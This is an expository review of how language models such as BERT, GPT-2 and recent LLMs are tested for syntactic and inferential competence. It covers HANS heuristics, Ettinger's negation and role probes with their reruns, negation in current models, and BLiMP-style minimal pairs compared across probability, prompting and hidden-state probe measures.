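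To check whether the model had simply memorised the templates, the researchers retrained it with some left out of the added data and tested it on those. BERT got every subject-object swap right. It also correctly rejected the inference from "Unless the senators ran, ..." to "The senators ran" every time, but it rejected the valid inference from "Because the banker ran, ..." to "The banker ran" 97% of the time. It had apparently replaced one crude rule with its opposite. On a test containing only the "unless" sentences, the retraining would have looked completely successful.

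Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to find out why BERT fails. BERT might lack the syntactic information it needs, or it might have that information but not use it because MNLI has too few examples that show why syntax matters for inference. The second explanation fits Goldberg's finding that BERT handles subject-verb agreement, which requires some way of identifying subjects. It also predicts that a few examples of one construction will help with others.

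They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as non-entailment. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", for example, became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs left BERT's score on MNLI at 84%, but changed its accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristics are wrong:

| HANS pairs | Before | After |
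|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager") | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 81% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs | 13% | 18% |

The first five rows are the lexical-overlap constructions, which together rose from 28% to 73%. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions are good evidence that BERT already had usable information about subjects and objects, since the added pairs only swapped the two. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the syntax of the new examples mattered. For passives, Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the information. The evidence for this is weaker, because a failure to transfer might also mean that BERT treats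 passives as a separate problem.

The repair also lowered accuracy from 96% to 77% on pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer. BERT's overall score on HANS therefore rose only from 57% to 62%, which obscures both a large improvement and a substantial loss.

### Where the weakness stands now

BERT still relies on lexical overlap when researchers fine-tune it on MNLI in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports scores of 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. A new method, which looks for shortcuts and trains BERT to rely on them less, raised the HANS score to 54%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. These results matter because researchers use NLI models in other systems. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), an NLI model used to check automatically extracted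 statements sometimes gave meaningless ones high entailment scores because they shared words with the source.

Large models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning or worked examples, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. On HANS, they cite 75% for GPT-3.5, and their own copies of BERT averaged 52%. Guessing gives 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so the gap between GPT-4o's two scores is larger than it looks. GPT-4o covered about 87% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MNLI, and 64% on HANS. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

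An overall score of 82% doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow the old heuristics, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% while its MNLI score fell to 75%. They attribute the rise to the diagrams exaggerating small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more likely to reject an entailment without improving its understanding of the sentences.

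Model size and worked examples in the prompt both affect scores on HANS. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They did poorly without worked examples and much better with even one, and the larger models did best. Contamination did not explain the results in two further models that the team trained, because almost none of the HANS pairs overlapped with the training text. Small models still do poorly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52% on HANS even with worked examples. Amplifying the attention heads that help it connect a word like "what" to its place in a question such as "What did the doctor see?" raised its score to 55%. The gain is small, but it connects the failure to particular parts of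 the network, which HANS alone cannot do.

A different shortcut, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also seems to affect mainly weaker models. Of the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the best, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged almost every syllogism by its logical form, while the smallest Llama models seemed to rely more on believability.

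*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests for inference heuristics by deleting words. If a model still gives the right answer without any of the nouns, it must be using the remaining words. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3. Some of the retained performance is legitimate, since verbs and negations also carry meaning, but the fine-tuned model depended least on the nouns. On RTE, another inference task from GLUE, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o 48%, so RoBERTa's MNLI result probably reflects cues in that dataset more than a general difference between older and newer models.

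## Negation and reversed roles in BERT, and whether the findings last

HANS tests BERT after fine-tuning, so some of BERT's failures on it come from the fine-tuning data. *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) tested the model as Google released it, in both the base (110 million parameters) and large (340 million) sizes, by having it fill in the last word of a sentence. In the paper's best-known result, on negation, both versions gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a". Li cites this as an example of a weakness that linguistic tests reveal.

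### Sentences from brain-response experiments

Psycholinguists commonly measure which words people expect in two ways. In a cloze task, people fill in the next word of an incomplete sentence, usually without time pressure, and a word's cloze probability is the proportion who choose it. The N400 is an electrical response at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is usually stronger when the word fits its context badly. The two measures often agree, but the N400 sometimes doesn't reflect information that people use when they have time to think.

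Ettinger took sentences from experiments in which the measures had diverged. The original researchers had made the right word in each sentence depend on one specific kind of information, and the N400 results showed that this information is easy to miss in fast prediction. The sentences also suit language models because the task is just to fill in a word, which requires no fine-tuning or probing classifier. The missing word always comes last, so the same test works for decoders. Ettinger was not trying to find out whether BERT processes language as people do.

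There are three test sets, and the number in each name is the number of items.

- CPRAG-102 tests commonsense inference. In one item, a man complains that after she kissed him he couldn't get the red color off his face, and finally asks her to stop wearing that ... The expected word is "lipstick". The bad completions are "mascara", which belongs to the same category, and "bracelet".
- ROLE-88 tests who did what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ..." and a bad one for "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ...".
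- NEG-136 tests negation. Its 72 simple items combine "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird" and "tree". Another 64 items come from a later experiment on whether negation is easier to process in sentences that people might plausibly say.

Ettinger measured how often the expected word was BERT's top prediction or among its top five, and how often BERT gave a good completion a higher probability than a bad one. For ROLE-88, the second measure compares the probability of "served" in the two contexts, which contain the same words in a different order. Ettinger also counted how often the difference in probability was greater than 0.01, a lenient threshold given how strongly people favour the good completions.

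| Test set (BERT base / large) | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top five | Good completion more probable | More probable by over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPRAG-102 | 24% / 35% | 53% / 53% | 74% / 79% | 44% / 59% |
| ROLE-88 | 15% / 14% | 27% / 38% | 75% / 86% | 32% / 43% |
| NEG-136, simple, without "not" | 39% / 44% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | all but one / all |
| NEG-136, simple, with "not" | not measured | not measured | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

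On the commonsense items, some of BERT's success came from individual words. When Ettinger shuffled the words in the first sentence of each item, top-five accuracy fell from 53% to 36% for BERT base and 39% for BERT large. Many of the items that BERT still got right had a telltale word, such as "touchdown" for "football". Without such a word, BERT often used only the second sentence. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbor. BERT large's first suggestions for the missing word were "car" and "house".

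BERT was only weakly sensitive to reversed roles. "Served" was its top prediction for both restaurant sentences, although BERT large gave it a probability 0.6 higher when the waitress was doing the serving. Replacing the customer or the waitress with a generic word such as "one" roughly halved the top-five accuracy of BERT large but made little difference to BERT base. The smaller model apparently relied on one noun or the other rather than on how the two were related.

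### What the robin sentences show

These were BERT large's top five predictions:

- "A robin is a ...": bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon
- "A robin is not a ...": robin, bird, penguin, man, fly

The first two words in the second list make the sentence false. The simple set contains 18 such nouns, and BERT chose the false category for all of them. Guessing would produce this result about once in 262,000 tries. The result is not an accident of the small sample, but 18 short sentences of a single form can't represent negation in general.

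Adding "not" did have some effect on BERT. Three of the five predictions changed, and the probability of "bird" may have fallen while staying above that of "tree". But BERT failed to reverse its preference, and it is debatable whether it should have. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people rarely write "A robin is not a tree", even though it is true. Ettinger similarly points out that a predictive model uses whichever cues are most reliable, and that negation often gives little indication of the next word.

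The additional items support this explanation. In sentences chosen to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", BERT base favoured the true completion in 88% of the negative cases and BERT large in all of them. In less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ...", both again scored 0%. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training text. These items come from only 16 contexts, but they show that BERT doesn't always get negation wrong.

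People's N400 responses to the robin sentences followed the same pattern as BERT's predictions. The responses indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "not", although they can tell which sentence is true when they have a moment to think.

### Two reruns with other models

*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied Ettinger's tests to six families of models. On the simple negative sentences, only BERT and its compressed version, DistilBERT, scored 0%. RoBERTa and the largest GPT-2 each scored 33%, and no model reached 50%.

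The higher scores mostly don't reflect progress. A model that ignores "not" ranks the same category higher with and without it, so its scores on the two kinds of sentence add up to 100%. BERT scored 100% and 0%, and RoBERTa 67% and 33%. Lialin and colleagues describe RoBERTa as sensitive to negation because its large version changed its predictions in a third of cases, but on balance those changes made it no more accurate than ignoring the word would have.

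Some of the scores may also be wrong. On the commonsense items, RoBERTa large had the expected word in its top five 82% of the time, yet it reportedly ranked that word above both bad completions only 29% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-2 never had the right category in its top five on the original affirmative sentences, but it had it there 38% to 64% of the time on a larger set where every other kind of model scored lower. An error in scoring these models seems more likely than a real pattern. The scores also depend on small details of format. Ettinger had put a full stop after the blank, and without it BERT's top-five accuracy on the commonsense items fell from 53% to 3%.

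*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded the simple negation set and the role set to about 1,500 sentences each, using templates for one version of the negation set and GPT-3 for the rest. The paper also calculated the probability that the original sets would detect a real difference between the two best models, which was only 0.26 for the role sentences and 0.01 for the negation sentences. Rankings based on the original sets are therefore very unreliable, though this doesn't affect BERT's score of 0 out of 18.

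BERT named the right category for every noun in the original affirmative sentences, but its top-five accuracy on the larger sets was between 54% and 65%. The new sentences often have more than one reasonable answer, and people's first answers matched the expected word only 59% of the time on the template set and 46% on the other set.

Shivagunde and colleagues also conclude that BERT is more sensitive to negation than earlier work suggested. They count a model as sensitive to a pair of sentences if adding "not" changes its top prediction. BERT large's score rose from 33% on the original pairs to 54% on the template set, and GPT-3 scored 100% on every set. But the new prediction doesn't have to be true. BERT large would count as sensitive on the robin sentences because its top prediction changed from "bird" to "robin". The finding doesn't contradict Ettinger's, because the two studies use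 "sensitivity" to mean different things.

The larger role set provides little evidence of whether models distinguish the roles. GPT-3 had the expected verb in its top five for only 25% of the sentences, although it had written the sentences itself. People's first answers matched the expected verb 10% of the time, and two annotators agreed barely more often than chance would predict, so a low score mainly reflects how many verbs would fit each sentence. Shivagunde and colleagues did not repeat Ettinger's comparison of the same verb in both contexts, which would have been more informative.

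### Negation in recent models

Current models usually answer questions rather than fill in blanks, so researchers have changed the tests. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks and added a negation to each, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city but Madrid would be an acceptable answer. Among the questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often its answer changed.

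| Model | Correct on the original questions | Changed its answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 63% |

(Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover four of the six benchmarks.)

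Even the best of these models repeated the original answer more than a third of the time when the question was negated. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to how often a model did this. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B, but was much more likely to repeat an answer such as "Madrid" when the question contained "not". When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right type, such as another city.

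These figures probably overstate how often negation causes trouble in practice. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are also not their companies' strongest models. Still, the test covers more than 50,000 question pairs and four ways of expressing negation, which makes it much broader than a test of 18 nouns.

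BERT's complete failure on simple negation is therefore not typical of recent models, which often reject the original answer but do not do so reliably. Yoon and colleagues also show that training can fix much of the problem. They trained Gemma 3 12B to move further away from its original answer the more confident it had been. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from the benchmark used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. The model's average on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.7.

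*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that understanding negation requires finding the negative expression and working out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The scope is easy to identify in the robin sentences and the capital questions. A model could do well on both and still misread a sentence such as "The doctor didn't leave because she was tired", which may mean that she left for another reason.

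### Why recent models fail

Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal components of four of the open models. In Gemma 3 12B, negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens others that supply the type of answer (a city), and activates neurons that promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons often promote the same alternative whatever the original answer was, so the model is especially likely to repeat the original answer when it matches that alternative. It is also more likely to repeat an answer it was confident in.

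The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One head gave 36% of its attention to the words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain". Negation reduced this to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it failed. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on the selected neurons, the model stopped repeating its original answer in about 41% of the failed cases. This is good evidence that weak suppression causes many of the errors, though more than half remained.

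Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that open models have components that process negation correctly, but that late-layer attention promotes simple shortcuts and overrides those components. Switching off those attention modules greatly improved accuracy. Both explanations may be right, for different questions. Either one goes further than Ettinger's test, which compared output probabilities and so couldn't show whether a model never processed the "not" or processed it and then lost the effect.

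### Old failures reported as current ones

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (earlier titled *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*), warns about how researchers use results like Ettinger's. Studies of a model's weaknesses usually appear well after the model itself, so someone who reads the recent literature will compare the successes of today's systems with the failures of older ones, and may take those failures as limits of the technology.

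Bowman's clearest example is a 2017 study in which adding misleading text to SQuAD paragraphs cut the best system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered paragraphs. Yet a 2020 paper by Linzen, one of the researchers behind HANS, cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years.

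The delay can reverse the conclusion. On a SuperGLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa is similar enough to BERT that researchers could usually have run the same tests on it with little extra work. Bowman thinks that understating what models can do is harmful as well as inaccurate. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Society also can't prepare for the effects of capable systems if experts underestimate them.

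Research on negation supports Bowman's reasoning, but it also shows that an old weakness can persist in a milder form. It would be wrong to cite Ettinger today as evidence that language models ignore negation, or to assume that newer models have solved the problem, and only new tests could have corrected either mistake. Ettinger's title and most of the conclusions are about BERT, but the paper also suggests that models trained to predict words may be poorly equipped to learn what "not" means. Later results make that suggestion look too pessimistic.

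### How far rerunning a probe helps

Li accepts Bowman's warning but replies that the lasting contribution of probing is its methods. The results for BERT and RoBERTa will go out of date, but as long as new models have similar layers of vectors, adapting an existing test to them will take researchers far less effort than inventing one.

This is a good defence of probing as a field of research, but a weaker defence of the claim that probing gives a global view of a model's weaknesses, because that view consists of results, which go out of date. Today's researchers can use a study from 2020 to decide what to test, but not to predict what they will find.

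Rerunning a test is also harder than Li suggests. The full stop and the doubtful GPT-2 scores show how easily a small change in format or scoring can distort the comparison. Companies also often restrict access to their models. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned only the five most likely words, so Shivagunde and colleagues couldn't calculate its top-ten accuracy. Yoon and colleagues could examine the internal workings of open models, but for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 they had only the answers. Ettinger's idea of comparing a sentence with its negation has lasted, but the sentences, the task and the scoring have all changed, so the difference between BERT's 0% and Claude Sonnet 5's 60% doesn't measure how much models have improved.

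Li concedes that researchers often can't explain why two models differ, and that applies here too. In Li's thesis, RoBERTa showed a layer-by-layer pattern on anomalous sentences that XLNet lacked, and Li could not explain why. Lialin and colleagues looked for an explanation across many models, but neither architecture nor size nor the amount of training data predicted the results. To address this, Li proposes training many versions of a model that differ in only one respect, which is expensive but becoming easier.

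The 2026 work on negation partly overcomes this limitation. It explains why one model succeeds on some questions and fails on others, and the explanation was good enough to guide a repair. It doesn't explain why Gemma 3 27B rejects its original answer more often than GPT-5.6 Luna does. Outside researchers can't use the same methods to find out because they have no access to Luna's hidden states.

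## Grammatical minimal pairs and three ways to measure what a model knows

Most tests of grammar in language models use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences where one is acceptable and the other contains an error. Researchers usually compare the probabilities a model gives the two sentences. They have also asked models directly which sentence is correct, and have trained classifiers to detect errors from the hidden states. These measures can give very different scores for the same model, and researchers disagree about which one best reflects the model's knowledge of grammar.

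### From single verbs to whole sentences

The method comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which took sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities a language model gave to the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The language model gave the wrong form the higher probability 6.8% of the time, but most of the sentences were easy. A network trained to guess the verb's number from the preceding nouns alone made fewer than 5% errors. With one attractor, such as "cabinet", between the subject and the verb, the language model was wrong about 33% of the time. A Google model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time.

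Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network needs more direct training than word prediction to learn agreement, but this was too pessimistic. As *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts, Gulordava and colleagues later trained LSTMs only to predict words and found that they handled agreement with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

Comparing two verbs works only if the error lies in a single word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier. Many errors don't meet both conditions. For example, "ever" usually needs a negative word before it, so "No students have ever lived here" is acceptable and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but the second becomes unacceptable only at "ever". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) therefore compares the probabilities of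 whole sentences.

A model only has to give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than its partner. The test doesn't set a minimum probability that every grammatical sentence should reach, because no such threshold can exist. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so some must be extremely improbable.

Because difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text, Marvin and Linzen also used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs. Their LSTM was right 94% of the time on sentences like "The author laughs". In sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", it was right only 50% of the time on the outer verb ("swims"), compared with 85% for people. On the inner verb ("love"), it scored 84% and people scored 78%.

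Some of the pairs differed in more than grammar. "Most students" is probably more common than "No students", and a simple model that counts short word sequences chose the wrong sentence in 94% of the simplest "ever" pairs. A low score on these pairs is therefore weak evidence about grammar. Scores also depended on the verb. On simple agreement, the LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) later found more generally that accuracy rises with the probability of the verb in its context.

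### BLiMP

The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers a much larger part of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs grouped into 12 categories. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, and some pairs differ only in word order.

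To see how the scoring works, suppose a decoder gives these (invented) log-probabilities, to base 2, to the words of one BLiMP pair:

| Word | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| These | −5 | −5 |
| casseroles | −15 | −15 |
| disgust / disgusts | −10 | −12 |
| Kayla | −13 | −14 |
| Total | −43 | −46 |

The acceptable sentence has the higher total, so the model gets this pair right. The difference of 3 means that the model gives the acceptable sentence 2³ = 8 times the probability of the unacceptable one. A model's BLiMP score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%.

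One third of the difference in this example comes from "Kayla", which follows the error. Words after the error can make a model more or less accurate. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could prefer "The cats are numerous" just because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous". When they compared only the probabilities of the critical word, the results were broadly similar, but one model, Transformer-XL, did much better on agreement than it had when they compared whole sentences.

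For an encoder, researchers use the substitute score that comes from hiding each word in turn, known as pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(S) = Σᵢ log₂ P(wᵢ | all the other words of S)

In this example the encoder makes four predictions per sentence. When it fills in "These ___ disgusts Kayla", the visible "disgusts" suggests a singular noun, which may lower the probability of "casseroles". A single error can therefore affect the score at several positions.

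The original study tested four decoders or older left-to-right models. These are the results for two of them, with the categories where GPT-2 did best and worst:

| Category | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns agree | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 92% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner and noun agree | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 85% | 93% | 92% |
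| Subject and verb agree | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| "Ever", "any" and similar words | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 52% | 79% | 88% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 65% | 71% | 87% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 47% | 71% | 85% |
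| All 12 categories | | 70% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

(Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move to the front.)

GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement and much worse at islands and quantifiers. Scores also varied within categories. An attractor lowered GPT-2's score on subject-verb agreement by 22 points, but Transformer-XL's by only 5. In another category, which tests questions such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", the models mostly detected a missing gap but not a gap that shouldn't be there. Warstadt and colleagues take this as a warning against inferring knowledge of a rule from success on one set of sentences.

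The human score of 88.6% is the average for individuals, who each judged 335 pairs. The majority answer of 20 people matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, suggest that the majority figure may be the more accurate baseline, since each person judged so few of the 67,000 pairs given to a model. Against that baseline, GPT-2 was 15 points behind people rather than 7.

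*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for often producing repetitive structures and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the concern about implausible meanings, noting that when a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, its partner is equally odd. That keeps the comparison within a pair fair, but it doesn't show that a model would do as well on the more varied sentences people write.

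BLiMP has since become a standard benchmark. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes it in a broad comparison of models, and the BabyLM challenge uses it to test models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Bazin and colleagues report that one entry, GPT-BERT, scored 86% after training on that much text. By comparison, GPT-2 trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens. A good overall score therefore no longer requires an enormous amount of text, although small models still do poorly on some rarer constructions.

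### Beyond English

Researchers have built similar sets for many other languages. A Chinese version has 16,000 pairs but covers fewer phenomena than BLiMP. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) explains that this is because Mandarin words change their form less than English words do. Georgian nouns take different cases depending on their role, so *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) compares three forms of each noun instead of two. A model must rank the correct form above both others, so guessing would give 33% accuracy.

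The broadest set is MultiBLiMP, which Jaap Jumelet and colleagues first released in 2025. It has 121,305 pairs in 101 languages. They took existing sentences with grammatical annotations and used a program to change one inflection in each. This makes the sentences more natural than BLiMP's, but the pairs test only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. Languages with little annotated text have few pairs, so their scores are less certain.

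### Asking the model directly

A speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version, so comparing probabilities differs from how people usually judge grammar. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three language models whether individual sentences were grammatical. The models' accuracy was close to chance, and they tended to answer "yes" whether or not the sentence was grammatical.

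Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in the same year that such failures don't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. To answer, a model has to understand the question and follow an instruction, and it may fail at this even if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In 2024 Hu and colleagues found that probability comparisons agreed with human judgements much better than the models' answers did.

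Evelina Leivada and colleagues objected that this holds models to a lower standard, because people can judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with. The objection is reasonable against claims that models match people in general, but it doesn't apply to BLiMP's own comparison, in which people also had to choose between the two sentences.

In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues used both measures on the same English pairs and found that chat models' probabilities reflected grammatical distinctions that the models got wrong when asked. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended this comparison to all 101 languages of MultiBLiMP and six families of open models. They tested each model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a chat model, trained further to follow instructions. They showed the model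 both sentences, with the correct one sometimes first and sometimes second, and told it to answer only "1" or "2", so a tendency to say "yes" could not affect the result.

These are the average scores for the largest model in each family:

| Model | Base, by probability | Base, when asked | Chat, by probability | Chat, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 84% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
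| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80% | 71% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 55% | 79% | 57% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 77% | 55% | 75% | 55% |

Llama 3.1's results fit Hu and Levy's explanation well. Its probabilities were nearly as good as Qwen 3.5's, but it did little better than guessing when asked. If the question measured only grammar, the two models should have scored similarly on it.

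Gemma 4 is an exception, because its chat version did better when asked than when measured by probability. It ranked first among the six chat models on one measure and fifth on the other. So asking doesn't always underestimate a model, and neither measure alone ranks models reliably.

The gap also depends on the language. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the chat version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scored 23 points lower when asked than when measured by probability. With 27 billion parameters, it scored only 4 points lower. In the languages with the least text, the gap was small at every size because the models had little knowledge to express. Even when measured by probability, they did not do much better than chance.

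Telling a model which language a test sentence was in sometimes helped. When Chen and Jumelet put a sentence such as "This is a sentence in German", written in German, before each test sentence, the chat models' average score by probability rose from 78% to 81%. The gain was largest in languages with little available text. Some apparent gaps in grammar may therefore reflect uncertainty about which language the sentence is in, though other explanations are possible.

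Chen and Jumelet also conclude that post-training, the extra training that produces a chat model, damages knowledge of grammar. In Gemma 4, 14.5% of the pairs went from right to wrong, and only 2.9% went from wrong to right. One of the lost pairs was "Many details remain / remains to be worked out", which has no attractor. The base model had tended to prefer the correct sentence less strongly in the pairs that were later lost. The size of the damage is uncertain because some of the drop may come from formatting. The base models received plain sentences, while the chat models received them formatted as a conversation, where an isolated sentence is unusual.

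### Detecting errors from hidden states

A sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, but it is probably more likely than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states separate grammar from these other influences.

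They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They ran both versions through six base models with one to nine billion parameters, and trained a probing classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The classifier was linear, meaning it computed a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, and it used only the final token's state. They trained one classifier for each layer and kept the layer that worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind.

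None of this training used BLiMP. On BLiMP's pairs, the probe scored 80% to 88%, depending on the model, while the models' probabilities scored 75% to 80%. Random damage looks quite different from BLiMP's errors, so the probe can't simply have memorised the kinds of sentence in the test. This makes the result stronger than if the probe had been trained on BLiMP.

The probe's advantage was larger when sentences did not come in pairs. Wang and colleagues measured this by calculating how often a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. On BLiMP, this happened 71% to 79% of the time with the probe, but only 58% to 62% of the time with the probabilities. The probabilities therefore distinguish acceptable sentences moderately well within pairs but only slightly better than chance across them, as Leivada's objection would suggest.

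The probe was more accurate than probabilities on some grammatical phenomena but not all. With the larger Gemma 2 model, the probe scored 91% and probabilities 71% on words like "ever", and 85% against 65% on argument structure. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, the probe scored 74% against 82%. It was also worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which supports the idea that it detects grammar rather than general oddness.

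The probabilities in this study may also be a weak baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78% on the BLiMP pairs, slightly less than GPT-2 had in 2019, despite far more training. The two studies scored sentences differently. Warstadt and colleagues used the total log-probability, while Wang and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens. If a model splits "disgusts" into two tokens but keeps "disgust" as one, the totals in the earlier example become these averages:

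- acceptable sentence: −43 / 4 = −10.75
- unacceptable sentence: −46 / 5 = −9.2

The unacceptable sentence now gets the better score, although the model's probabilities have not changed. Wang and colleagues report that averages worked better than totals overall, so this effect can't fully explain the probe's advantage on pairs, but the scoring could account for part of it.

### Why two studies of probes seem to disagree

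Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, published two months later, found that a probe generally did worse than probabilities. They deliberately used an even simpler classifier. It averages the hidden states of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, and takes the difference between the two averages:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

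A new sentence with hidden state **x** counts as grammatical if θ·**x** is above zero. (Li and Kim first shift the hidden states so that their overall average is zero.)

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and that the averages were (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ = (2, 1). The probe might give these scores to an invented minimal pair:

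| Sentence | Hidden state | θ·x | Label from the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.6 | Ungrammatical (wrong) |
| Unacceptable | (−1.0, 0.2) | −1.8 | Ungrammatical (right) |

With the fixed threshold of zero, the probe classifies only one of the two sentences correctly. If the task is instead to pick the better sentence, the probe gets it right, because −0.6 is higher than −1.8. Both sentences might score low for a shared reason, such as an unusual subject, and comparing them removes that effect.

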